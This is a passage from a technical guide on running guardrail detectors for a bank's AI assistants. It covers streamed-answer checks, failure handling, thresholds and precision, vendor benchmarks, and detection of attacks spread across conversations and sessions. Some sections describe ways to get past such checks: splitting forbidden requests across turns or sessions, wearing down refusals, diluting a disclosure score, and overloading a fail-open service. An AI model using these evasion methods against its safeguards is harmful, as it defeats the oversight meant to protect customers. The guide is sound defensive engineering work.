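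Chen also reports a mean of 14.3 milliseconds from an offline test, but that test used a stricter confidence threshold and word statistics calculated in advance. In live use, preparing the text was most of the first check's work. A buyer given a figure like this should ask the vendor what it excludes.

### Streamed answers

Most chat applications stream their answers, showing the words as the model generates them. At 50 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes six seconds, and most people would rather read during that time than look at an empty screen. Streaming is awkward for a guardrail because the customer starts reading the answer before it is complete.

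The bank can check the answer at the end, hold each chunk until it passes, or show the text at once and cut it off if it fails a check. The table compares these options for a 300-token answer, assuming each check takes 60 milliseconds.

| Method | First text appears | Answer complete | Checks | Unchecked text the customer may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check at the end | 6.06 s | 6.06 s | 1 | None |
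| Hold chunks of 200 tokens | 4.06 s | 6.06 s | 2 | None |
| Hold chunks of 50 tokens | 1.06 s | 6.06 s | 6 | None |
| Show at once, check every 50 tokens | 0.02 s | 6.00 s | 6 | About 53 tokens |

Holding 50 tokens delays the first text by about 1.06 seconds, because the model takes one second to generate them and the detectors take 0.06 seconds to check them. The model generates the next chunk while the detectors check the last one, so the delay doesn't grow with each chunk. The full answer arrives 0.06 seconds late, although it comes in bursts unless the application smooths them out.

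Checking at the end of the response gives the detectors the most context but removes the benefit of streaming. The security company F5 does this on some of its connections to model vendors. According to F5's *streaming support*, these connections collect the full streamed response and return it in one piece.

Checking a streamed answer in smaller chunks lets the first text appear sooner but requires more checks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks for its agents, or roughly 12 tokens of English, so a 300-token answer would need about 24 checks. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails*, the documentation for a plugin for the company's gateway, describes the same trade-off. The plugin checks only inputs by default, so using it to check replies requires changing a setting.

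#### Showing first and cutting off later

By default, AWS and Microsoft both hold text until it has been checked, but customers can choose to show it immediately in applications where speed matters most. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* states that the faster mode doesn't support masking sensitive information. Masking would come too late, since the text has already been sent by the time the check finishes.

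In *Content streaming*, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation. That is around 250 tokens, or five seconds of text at the bank's speed. Microsoft recommends the faster mode for uses such as internal development tools, and the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, such as the bank's assistant. When Microsoft (2023) introduced the faster mode, customers had to apply for approval to use it, but now any customer can turn it on.

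Microsoft advises applications in this mode to redact the text they have already displayed. This is better than leaving it there, but the customer may already have read it or taken a screenshot, or a screen reader may have spoken it aloud. Speech already played on a voice call can't be redacted.

By default, NVIDIA's guardrail software shows text to users before checking it, though an administrator can set it to check first. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default chunk of 200 tokens and describes the buffer as filling before any text goes out, in both modes. If the software works as described, the bank's customers would wait four seconds for the first words and still receive them unchecked. Checking first would add only the time the check takes.

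The application also needs to handle an answer that stops halfway. NVIDIA's software ends the stream with a machine-readable error, which the application has to turn into a message that a customer can understand. The application should also delete the partial answer from the conversation history, or the model may continue from it in the next turn.

#### Violations that cross a boundary

If one chunk ends with "At your age, you'd do better to" and the next begins with "sell your shares", a detector that checks them separately may find no recommendation in either. Overlapping the checks reduces this problem. By default, NVIDIA keeps the last 50 tokens of each chunk and includes them in the next check. The second check covers tokens 151 to 400, but the customer receives only the new tokens, 201 to 400. The detectors process 250 tokens for every 200 new ones, or 25% more text.

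An overlap can catch only violations that fit inside the window. Fifty tokens are enough for an account number, but too few for advice whose meaning depends on something three paragraphs earlier. The service can instead check the whole answer so far whenever a new chunk arrives. For a 300-token answer in chunks of 50, it would then process 1,050 tokens rather than 300.

Even with an overlap, part of a violation can reach the customer. If a chunk ends after six of the eight digits in an account number, the detectors may pass it, and the customer sees those six digits before the next check finds the rest. The checkpoint can prevent this by holding back the last 20 tokens of each chunk until the next check has passed. The first text still appears after 1.06 seconds, but it is 20 tokens shorter.

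#### Judging an unfinished answer

Detectors trained on complete answers have trouble with fragments. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) notes that their accuracy improves as more of the answer becomes available, so they tend to stop harmful answers late. The paper describes a monitor that runs alongside the model and classifies the output after every token. The researchers trained it on a dataset they built of about 29,000 prompts and responses, with a label on each token, and the training had it use what the whole response revealed when classifying its parts.

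Labelling every token takes a lot of work, and it isn't always clear which token makes an answer harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) avoids this labelling with StreamGuard, a guard model that estimates how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. For training, the researchers generate many continuations of the same unfinished answer and measure how harmful they are. If seven out of ten equally likely continuations were harmful and the rest harmless, the training target would be 0.7.

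StreamGuard's developers report an F1 score of 81.9 on streamed answers, compared with 80.4 for a streaming version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The gain is small and was measured on standard safety tests, and it is weak evidence of how well StreamGuard would detect violations of rules such as INV-3.

The bank also has to decide how to act on a forecast. "Many people your age" could lead to a fact or a recommendation. If the bank cuts the answer off there, it may block something harmless, and its records will contain no violation to show an auditor. A more cautious use would be to hold the text when the forecast is high, instead of showing it at once, so that another detector can judge the words the model actually produces.

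### When the check fails

The checkpoint may get no verdict if the service crashes, the network goes down or a detector takes too long. Somebody has to decide in advance what happens to the reply in that case.

#### Timeouts and retries

A timeout limits how long the checkpoint waits. Setting it at ten times the mean delay of the bank's chain would give about 240 milliseconds, but the second check always takes 400, so it would time out every time. If the checkpoint then let the replies through, it would deliver all 10,400 replies that the first check had flagged. The timeout has to be long enough for replies that go through both checks, and if the second check still fails, the checkpoint should act on the first check's verdict.

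Retries help with brief faults, but they can make an overload worse. If each failed request leads to three more attempts, an overloaded service may receive up to four times its normal traffic. PayPal's gateway retries a request once, on a different model endpoint, and only if the connection failed or the first endpoint reported that it was unavailable. Sasidharan and colleagues chose this limit to avoid adding load during a vendor's outage. The same rule would suit calls to a guardrail service if the retry goes to another copy of the service and fits within the remaining time.

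#### PayPal's failure rules

Sasidharan and colleagues list what PayPal's gateway does when each component fails:

| What fails | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| The service that makes access decisions | Rejects the request |
| The evaluation of a spending limit | Denies the request if the limit is in force, and only logs the error in shadow mode |
| The check for sensitive data in a prompt | Doesn't send the prompt |
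| The configuration at start-up | Doesn't start |
| A policy update | Keeps the last good version |
| The metrics service | Lets traffic through as usual |

The row on spending limits is useful for guardrails too, because a rule in shadow mode should never block anything, even when it breaks.

#### What an outage costs the bank

Suppose the bank's guardrail service is available 99.9% of the time. On average, 1,000 of the million daily responses then get no verdict. If the service fails closed, it withholds all 1,000. If it fails open, they go out unchecked. At a rate of one violation in 2,000 responses, they would contain 0.5 violations on average. Failing closed would therefore withhold about 2,000 harmless answers for each violation it stopped.

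These numbers are calculated as if outages happened at random. Often they don't, so the case for failing open is weaker than it seems. Long answers take longer to check and time out more often. An attacker who learns that the service fails open can try to overload it first. Downtime also tends to come in blocks. An availability of 99.9% allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, and if all of it came at once, about 365,000 responses would go out unchecked, including some 180 violations. Failing closed would instead shut down all 20 applications for a working day.

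Failing closed on everything also withholds more answers with each added detector. If a reply needs verdicts from six detectors that fail independently, each available 99.9% of the time, all six are available only 99.4% of the time. The bank would then withhold about 6,000 answers a day instead of 1,000, many of them because a detector that hardly matters for that reply has failed.

The better approach is to choose by rule, according to how much harm one missed violation would do and whether another detector covers it. There is often something between silence and an unchecked answer:

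| What fails | What the bank could do |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the customer's accounts | Fail closed for any reply that contains an account number. Deliver the rest. |
| Guard model that applies INV-3 | Fail closed for replies that mention investments, which a simple word search can find, and offer an adviser appointment |
| Small classifier for abuse | Fail open while the guard model with built-in categories still works |
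| Off-topic detector | Fail open |
| Any check on a letter from the complaints tool | Keep the letter in a queue until the service recovers |

When a check fails open, the checkpoint should record the reply as unchecked and keep a copy. Otherwise, the dashboard may count the reply as passed. Once the service recovers, it can run the missed checks. At 30 checks a second, 1,000 replies would take about 33 seconds, and the bank would then know which customers it needs to contact.

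## Setting thresholds and reading accuracy figures

Someone has to choose a threshold for each detector that returns a score. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless replies. Published accuracy figures can mislead whoever chooses, because they usually come from test sets with a high share of violations, while at the bank only 1 response in 2,000 is a violation.

### Precision when violations are rare

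Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 450 of the bank's 500 daily violations and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,500 harmless responses, or 9,995. Precision is 450 / (450 + 9,995), or 4.3%, so about 22 of every 23 flags are false alarms.

If recall stayed at 90%, a false positive rate of 0.1% would cut false alarms to about 1,000 and raise precision to 31%. But recall would probably fall if the bank only raised the threshold, because a higher threshold also lets more violations through. To keep recall at 90%, the bank needs a better detector or more information, such as the customer's account list.

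The general formula, where v is the share of outputs that break the rule, is:

precision = recall × v / (recall × v + false positive rate × (1 − v))

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for misbehaving AI agents, applies this formula to a test set in which 8.1% of cases are violations. One detector, a language model acting as a judge, has a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, which gives a precision of about 60%. The same rates would give the bank a precision of 0.8%. Another detector has a recall of 86% but flags 78% of harmless cases. Its precision is 8.9%, hardly better than the 8.1% from flagging cases at random.

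Accuracy, the share of all outputs that a detector judges correctly, is even less useful here, because a detector that never flagged anything would judge 99.95% of the bank's responses correctly.

Precision is lower for a detector that checks a single rule than for the whole service, because the 500 violations are spread over all the rules. If 50 of them are investment advice, a detector for INV-3 that also catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant replies would find 45 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, for a precision of 0.4%. Running the detector only on relevant replies raises precision considerably. If 20,000 replies a day mention investments and contain all 50 violations, checking only those replies reduces false alarms to about 200 and raises precision to 18%.

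### What a second check adds

The bank can pass the 10,445 flagged replies to a second, slower check, as in the chain described earlier. Suppose that on these replies the second check has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It keeps about 428 of the 450 real violations and about 500 of the 9,995 false alarms. Precision rises to 46%, while overall recall falls to 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95).

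The second check has a higher false positive rate than the first but still raises precision more than tenfold, because violations make up 4.3% of the replies it receives, compared with 0.05% of all replies. Precision is easiest to calculate with odds. Each check multiplies the odds that a flagged reply is a violation by the check's recall divided by its false positive rate. The bank starts with odds of 1 to 1,999. The first check multiplies them by 90 and the second by 19, which gives odds of 1,710 to 1,999, or a precision of 46%.

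This arithmetic is correct only if the two checks make errors independently, and in practice they often don't. Two language models can misclassify a sentence such as "Many people your age hold bonds" for the same reason. If the second check kept 20% of the first check's false alarms instead of 5%, about 2,000 would remain and precision would be 18%. The bank should measure the second check on replies that the first has flagged, because a false positive rate measured on ordinary replies would probably be too low. Two detectors of different kinds are less likely to share mistakes than two versions of the same guard model.

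### Weighing false alarms against misses

Precision alone can't settle where the threshold should be, because a false alarm and a miss rarely do the same amount of harm. Suppose a reply has probability p of being a violation, a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M. Blocking the reply is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Delivering the reply has an expected cost of p × M. Blocking is cheaper when

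(1 − p) × F < p × M, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If a wrongly blocked reply costs the bank £2 in staff time and annoyance, and a missed violation costs £200, the threshold is 2 / 202, or about 1%. Because one miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, the bank should block a reply even when 98 out of 100 replies like it are harmless.

With these invented costs, the arrangements above compare as follows:

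| Arrangement | Violations missed per day | Harmless replies blocked per day | Precision | Cost of errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 500 | 0 | None flagged | £100,000 |
| One check, false positive rate 1% | 50 | 9,995 | 4.3% | About £30,000 |
| Both checks | 72 | 500 | 46% | About £15,500 |
| One check, false positive rate 0.1%, same recall | 50 | 1,000 | 31% | About £12,000 |

Even the check with 4.3% precision is far better than no check. The bottom row has lower precision than the two checks together, but it costs less because it misses fewer violations.

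Each rule needs its own costs. If delivering a stranger's account number costs £5,000, the threshold for blocking falls to 0.04%. If writing a customer's school essay costs the bank £1, the threshold rises to 67%. The threshold also depends on the action taken. Holding a letter from the complaints tool costs little because a member of staff reads it anyway, so that tool can use a lower threshold than the customer assistant. If a flag goes to a reviewer, F has to include the reviewer's time.

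The rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, that blocking prevents all the harm, and that the costs of separate errors add up. The last assumption is doubtful, since a customer who gets ten wrong refusals in a week may close the account. The bank also won't know M exactly. If M could be anywhere from £100 to £400, the threshold lies between about 2% and 0.5%, and the bank can check whether its choice of detector changes within that range.

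### When a score is a probability

The cost rule requires a probability, but most detectors' scores are not probabilities. Scores are calibrated if they match the actual violation rate: for example, 80% of replies scored 0.8 are violations.

To test this, the bank can have people label a set of replies, sort the replies into groups by score, and compare each group's average score with its actual share of violations. Suppose it does this with 1,000 replies from conversations about investments:

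| Average score in the group | Replies | Violations | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 900 | 9 | 1% | 4 points |
| 0.50 | 60 | 12 | 20% | 30 points |
| 0.95 | 40 | 26 | 65% | 30 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of replies in each group. Here it is 0.90 × 4 + 0.06 × 30 + 0.04 × 30 = 6.6 percentage points.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured this error for existing guard models on public benchmarks. The lowest average error was 14.4% for users' prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for models' responses, from MD-Judge. Both are above 10%, the study's threshold for poor calibration. The models were mostly overconfident, and several, including Llama Guard, gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence. Newer models may be better calibrated.

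A detector with a low average error can still be badly calibrated at high scores. The detector in the table is below the 10% mark because the 900 easy replies dominate the average, but its high scores, which belong to the replies the bank would block, are 30 points too high. Good calibration also doesn't prove that a detector can distinguish violations from compliant replies. A detector that gave every reply a score of 0.0005 would match the bank's violation rate perfectly and catch no violations.

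A score that is well calibrated on one set of texts can be far too high on another where violations are rarer. Suppose half the texts in a vendor's test set are violations, and 90% of the texts that score 0.9 are violations, which is odds of 9 to 1. At the bank, one reply in 2,000 is a violation, so the odds before any check are 1 to 1,999 instead of 1 to 1. The same score there means odds of 9 to 1,999, or a probability of about 0.45%. If blocking a harmless reply costs £2 and delivering a violation costs £200, the bank should deliver that reply and block only those that score above about 0.95. This conversion works only if both the violations and the harmless replies resemble those in the vendor's test set.

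### Choosing a threshold from labelled replies

Software can correct miscalibrated scores by fitting a curve that converts each score into the share of replies at that score that people labelled as violations. The bank can also leave the scores unconverted, try each possible threshold on labelled replies, and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This second method requires only that violations tend to score higher than harmless replies.

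A default threshold of 0.50 may be far from the best one. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, describes a model that assigns 0.40 to every failure and 0.10 to everything else. A threshold of 0.50 would miss every failure, although 0.30 would separate the two groups perfectly. Saha recommends setting minimums for precision and recall first, then choosing the best threshold that meets both. For an automatic alerting system, Saha suggests a minimum of 80% for each. Meeting those minimums on the bank's traffic would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, which few detectors of free text are likely to reach in a single step.

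A threshold looks more accurate on the replies used to choose it than on new ones, because it has been fitted to their quirks. Saha therefore uses five-fold cross-validation. The software divides the labelled examples into five parts, chooses a threshold on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. For Uber's policy tests, Pal and colleagues also keep near-duplicates and messages from the same conversation in the same part. This precaution applies here too, since otherwise the threshold would be tested on texts almost identical to those used to choose it.

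Random samples would contain too few violations, so the bank should collect two sets, one of known violations to measure recall and one of ordinary harmless replies to measure the false positive rate. It should then combine the two rates using the precision formula. Dynamo AI's *How to Evaluate Guardrails*, a vendor's guide, recommends at least 100 labelled samples. For detectors that check outputs, it specifies that each sample include the user's prompt, the response and the correct label.

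A hundred samples are enough to show that a detector doesn't work, but not to confirm that its false positive rate is low. If a detector flags none of 100 harmless replies, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. For the bank, that would mean about 30,000 false flags a day. To confirm a rate below 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 harmless replies without a single false flag. Recall is uncertain too. If the detector catches 90 out of 100 violations, its true recall could be roughly 82% to 95%.

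### Uber's results

Uber's own researchers built the benchmark of 2,180 messages described earlier and ran the test. The messages include users' requests and agents' replies for four agents, which handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. The researchers wrote attacks from templates, partly because the language model they used for other messages refused to write them. They made the hardest out-of-scope messages by giving one agent a request that was valid for another. About 17% of the 2,076 messages they built for the four agents exactly repeat another message, so the test contains somewhat fewer distinct messages than its total suggests.

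The main results leave out messages that mix permitted and forbidden content. About half of the remaining messages should be blocked. The right-hand column applies each configuration's error rates to the bank's violation rate.

| What the guard model received | Accuracy | Violations approved | Harmless messages blocked | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 violation in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
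| A general description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% | 95.3% | 1.0% |
| First allowlist | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 96.0% | 1.2% |
| Refined allowlist | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 96.3% | 1.3% |
| Blocklist only | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 85.4% | 0.3% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 92.2% | 0.6% |

Most of the improvement came from out-of-scope messages. The first allowlist raised the share caught from 57.3% to 83.3%, and refining it added another ten percentage points. With only a blocklist, the guard model caught 14.5%.

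The benchmark is poor evidence of what the bank's dashboard would look like. The refined allowlist and the two lists together differ in accuracy by only one percentage point, but at the bank, the refined allowlist would block about 36,000 harmless responses a day and the two lists together about 82,000.

Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows less than 2% of those it should stop. These rates also come from Uber. If the bank's service had error rates of exactly 1% and 2%, its precision would be about 4.7%. The researchers warn that the share of messages a guardrail blocks is not an error rate, because only labelled examples can show which blocks were mistakes. A later section covers how to estimate the number of messages wrongly allowed.

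### Red Hat's comparison and other tests of decision models

*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), published by Red Hat in October 2026, compares Red Hat's guardrails with TypeSafe's Jev decision models on safety performance, cost and latency. A decision model is a newer kind of detector that takes a text and a written question and returns a probability for each possible answer, often without generating any words. One of Cyril's two co-authors, Misiura, also co-wrote the description of Red Hat's TrustyAI. The comparison may still be sound, but since Red Hat was testing its own product, a buyer would benefit from tests by people who make neither product.

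In one of the two such tests that include Jev, Saha ran six decision models on 100 logs from an apartment-leasing assistant, which people had labelled as containing an error or not. Three of the six could reach 80% precision and 80% recall at the same threshold, but Jev could not. With only 100 logs, a few different labels could change that result.

Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* describes a larger test. The email security company ran 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails modelled on difficult cases from its own work. Abnormal removes suspected attacks from customers' inboxes, so each false alarm hides a legitimate email. It therefore measured how many attacks each model caught at 99% precision. Most models caught only a small fraction. Jev still compared well for its price, and OpenAI's decision model caught far more attacks than most.

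Emails and leasing logs are very different from a bank assistant's replies, so the bank can't use either test to decide whether to buy Jev. Abnormal's method is still worth copying. The bank can choose the precision or false positive rate it can tolerate, then compare what each product catches at that level.

### Comparing products fairly

Two products with different thresholds are hard to compare. Suppose product A has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, while product B has 70% and 0.5%. A may be the better detector, or its vendor may just have chosen a lower threshold. The fair test is to adjust the thresholds until both products have the same false positive rate, then compare recall.

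*Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own product, compares that product with a competitor, Lakera Guard, at the same false positive rate. For each public dataset, it uses the rate that other researchers measured for Lakera. It also rejects one of Lakera's published figures as a basis for comparison, because that figure came from Lakera's internal benchmark, with a model that Lakera tunes for each customer. The figure may be true for customers who pay for the tuning, but it doesn't describe the product as delivered. The vendor has an interest in the outcome, but matching the false positive rates removes one easy way to make a product look better than it is.

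GuardionAI, another vendor, ranks products by F1 in its *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, which covers inputs that try to override a model's instructions. Its own product ranks first, with an F1 of 86.3%, recall of 84.6% and a false positive rate of 16.3%. AWS's guardrail has an F1 of 10.8%. It caught only 5.7% of the attacks, but its false positive rate was 0.3%.

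The published precision and recall imply that nearly 60% of the test inputs were attacks. When attacks are that common, F1 favours a product that flags a lot. On traffic like the bank's, the leading product would block about 163,000 harmless messages a day. At £2 per message, that would cost more than three times as much as having no guardrail. AWS's product would avoid most of those false alarms but would stop hardly any attacks. Neither product is suitable at these settings, and a different threshold might change the ranking completely.

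#### Independent comparisons

Fully independent comparisons are hard to find. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* comes close. The company partnered with NVIDIA, which makes several of the tested models, but says it did the analysis independently, and it publishes the prompts it used. Each model classified the same 7,232 user prompts from three public datasets, and the company reports both the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts allowed. It concludes that no single guardrail is best, since the right one depends on whether missing an unsafe prompt or blocking a safe one is worse.

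The test's main limitation for the bank is that it included no assistant replies. The headline score also gives the three datasets equal weight, although one has 5,083 prompts and another only 450, so each prompt in the small dataset counts about 11 times as much as one in the large dataset. The small dataset includes safe prompts chosen for their alarming words, and 44% of its prompts are unsafe. The large dataset is real chatbot traffic, and about 7% of its prompts are toxic. The result for the large dataset is probably the better guide to ordinary use, even though 7% is 140 times the bank's violation rate.

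The consultancy ML6 compared four ready-made guardrail products in scenarios for company assistants, which are closer to the bank's use. Customers set their own banned topics and thresholds in such products, so the results depend as much on the configuration as on the product.

### Why figures change from one test to the next

Different datasets can give the same guard model very different scores. In tests by Wang and Li, Meta's LlamaGuard4-12B had an F1 of 98.0% on one set of English prompts and 51.3% on another. An average over several datasets can also depend heavily on one of them. Wang and Li's own model has the highest average on English responses, 88.5%, which is eight points ahead of the next best. It leads by about 25 points on one dataset, and without that dataset its overall lead shrinks to about two points.

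Part of the variation comes from the datasets' different policies. At its strict setting, which counts controversial content as unsafe, the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 69.5% on the ToxicChat dataset and 90.8% on the Aegis dataset. At its loose setting, it scored 82.8% on ToxicChat and 76.3% on Aegis. The people who labelled Aegis apparently applied a stricter standard. An F1 score therefore measures agreement with rules that someone else wrote, and no public dataset contains INV-3.

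A guardrail's results can vary even between similar policies. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests guardrails against the rules of particular fields, including law. AWS's guardrail had an average false positive rate of 11.3% on one set of legal items and 5.5% on another.

Accuracy also varies by language. In Wang and Li's tests, the F1 of NVIDIA's NemoGuard-8B fell from 81.6% on English prompts to 60.7% on a Chinese version of the same dataset. A bank whose customers write in several languages needs separate figures for each, because an overall average can hide a language in which the detector hardly works.

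A model may also have been trained on a public dataset, in which case a high score on it partly reflects memorisation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts. The best was 85.3% accurate, but results differed between prompts from public benchmarks and new ones. The study suggests that training on the benchmark prompts may explain the difference, and recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they handle unfamiliar text. The bank can do this with its own labelled replies, as long as it doesn't publish them or give them to the vendor.

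Even one company's figures for one model can differ. The guard model that Pal and colleagues chose for Uber let through 15% of a general set of attacks on a production agent. On their benchmark, the same model let through 3% of attacks when it had the refined allowlist. The smallest candidate let through only 11% of the general set, but it blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests.

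A figure from the bank's own traffic goes out of date too. People who want to get past a detector change their approach once it starts to block them, so recall measured on last year's attacks may overstate recall on this year's. Model updates can also shift the scores while the threshold stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this problem in detectors that depend on another model's internal calculations. It counts a detector as damaged if an update at least doubles or at least halves its false positive rate.

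The bank could use the same limits after every update to a detector or to the model behind it. If the false positive rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the service would flag another 1,000 harmless responses a day, and the bank would soon learn of the fault from complaints. A drop to 0.05% would be easier to miss because it would look like an improvement. It may mean that scores have fallen for all responses, including violations, so the bank should measure recall again before accepting the change.

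## Detecting patterns across conversations and applications

Some problems don't show up in any single output. A customer may work towards forbidden advice through ten questions that each have an acceptable answer. One account may try the same trick on the customer assistant, the complaints tool and a mortgage chatbot, so each application records only one odd request. After a model update, an assistant may misquote rates three times as often, although each wrong rate looks like an ordinary mistake. A central service receives events from all 20 of the bank's applications, so it can look for these patterns if it keeps some record of earlier checks.

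### Scoring a whole conversation

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* uses the term conversational risk accumulation for cases where a conversation breaks policy as a whole even though each turn passes its own check. The paper's method calculates three signals after each turn.

The first is drift, which the software calculates as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embedding of the user's opening request and the embedding of a summary of the conversation so far. Customers often change the subject for innocent reasons, so the researchers treat drift as weak evidence.

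The second signal is disclosed information. For each person or organisation in the replies, the software tracks which facts the model has revealed. Each fact has a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. The software adds up the weights of the revealed facts, then multiplies the total by the square of the fraction of listed facts that the model has revealed.

Suppose someone asks the bank's assistant about a branch manager, and the bank has assigned weights to six facts about her: her name (0.05), role and branch (0.10 each), working hours and direct number (0.20 each), and home address (0.35). Revealing her name, role and branch gives a score of 0.25 × (3/6)², or 0.06. Revealing everything except her address raises the score to 0.65 × (5/6)², or 0.45. Each answer might be harmless alone, but together they would help someone impersonate her.

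The third signal is a fall in refusals. The software marks each reply that refuses or hedges, then fits a straight line to the marks from the last six turns. A downward slope may mean that the user's repeated attempts are making the model less likely to refuse. The signal needs six turns of data, so it cannot flag a conversation before the sixth turn.

The simplest way to combine the signals is to convert each to a scale of 0 to 1 and take a weighted sum. The default weights are 0.35 for drift, 0.45 for disclosure and 0.20 for refusals, and a total of 0.45 triggers a warning. If the conversation about the manager has a raw drift of 0.5, drift adds 0.09 and disclosure adds 0.20. Refusals add 0.10 even if they haven't changed, because the conversion maps no change to 0.5. The total is 0.39, so there is no combined warning, although the disclosure signal is well above its own warning level of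 0.20.

A user can also lower the disclosure signal by getting the assistant to name more people, because the formula divides the disclosure total by the highest possible total for everyone mentioned. If the assistant names nine of the manager's colleagues, the signal drops from 0.45 to about 0.05.

The researchers use the weighted sum mainly to explain scores. Their main detector, CRA-Net, is a small neural network that uses the three signals and details such as reply length to update its score after every turn. The network takes under a millisecond for an eight-turn conversation, but calculating the signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn. At 128 turns, this rises to 1.7 seconds because the software recalculates them over the whole history.

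### How well session scoring worked

The main benchmark has 1,200 synthetic conversations of eight turns each. In the harmful half, the user splits up a forbidden request, wears down the model's refusals or collects facts about a target. The other half are harmless conversations on matching topics.

The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the second set, a language model reworded the templates behind the conversations. The last column uses thresholds chosen to catch 90% of harmful conversations.

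| Method | AUROC, original wording | AUROC, reworded | Harmless conversations flagged, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.569 | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net trained to ignore the type of attack | 0.919 | 0.919 | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole conversation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

CRA-Net's near-perfect first result came partly from memorising the templates. The version trained to ignore attack types held up better, but it still performed poorly on types missing from its training. After training on four types, it had an AUROC of only 0.259 on split-up requests, so it usually ranked harmless conversations as more dangerous than the attacks.

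False positives depend heavily on the threshold. The researchers scored 1,000 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats, after removing any with unsafe keywords. The version trained to ignore attack types flagged all of them at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The researchers chose 0.492 using the same 1,000 conversations, so new ones could easily give a different result.

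Even zero false alarms in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of 0.3%. If the bank's million daily responses came from 250,000 conversations, that rate would produce 750 false alarms a day. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It reports that the detector caught 90% of attacks at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one, but raising a threshold can't catch more attacks. For an earlier version, the false positive rate on ShareGPT is 0% in the text and 60% in a table.

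The most realistic test used 750 attack conversations from human red-teaming and 222 harmless ones, each with three user turns. CRA-Net generally scored the attacks higher than the harmless conversations, with an AUROC of 0.919. But at the threshold carried over from the synthetic benchmark, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless conversations. Qwen3Guard, given whole transcripts, had an AUROC of 0.997. The paper lists a 100% false positive rate for Qwen3Guard at the 90% detection point, which is hard to reconcile with that AUROC.

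*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, 2026) describes another network that follows a conversation turn by turn. It has an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two existing guard models, and adds less than 20 milliseconds of latency. Albrethsen works for a company in this field.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes its deployment patterns for company assistants, AI agents and teaching tools as untested sketches, and the researchers have not measured false positives on any company's customer logs. The bank should therefore start by using session scores to choose conversations for people to read. It should also test an ordinary guard model on whole transcripts, since that may work better than a specialised network.

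### Linking sessions and applications

A user can avoid a session score by opening a new conversation for each question. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested this by splitting two harmful tasks into steps and trying them on nine models. The attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time in a single prompt, 26% when spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own conversation.

One detector uses an expert-written list of the components each attack needs. A phishing attack, for example, needs a fake login page and a convincing email. After each session, a language model identifies which components the replies supplied, and the service adds them to a record under the user's ID. The service flags the user once the record contains enough components of one attack. Harmless sessions and repeated requests leave the record unchanged, so an attacker can't use them to dilute the evidence.

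A detector that judged each session separately had a recall of 44.6% and a precision of 96.2% on 336 scenarios. Linking the sessions raised recall to 75.0%, and the reported F1 implies a precision of about 95%. The method can find only attacks that somebody has already broken into components, and the test covered only two kinds of harm.

Giving a model the entire history is a less reliable alternative. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested 26 attacks spread across sessions, with the messages rewritten to look like authorised work. A language model that judged sessions separately found 14. One that read the full log found 13, but it found 19 when it read a selection of up to 50 high-signal messages instead. The full logs fitted easily into the model's context window, so the problem was probably the amount of harmless text around the evidence. With only 26 attacks,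 these differences are suggestive at best.

Probing can be easier to detect because attackers repeat similar requests. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-duplicates of refused requests and for sudden changes in what a user is trying to do. The bank's service could compare the embeddings of refused requests across all 20 applications. If one account sends four similar requests to three applications within an hour, the service should alert the security team, even if every application refused.

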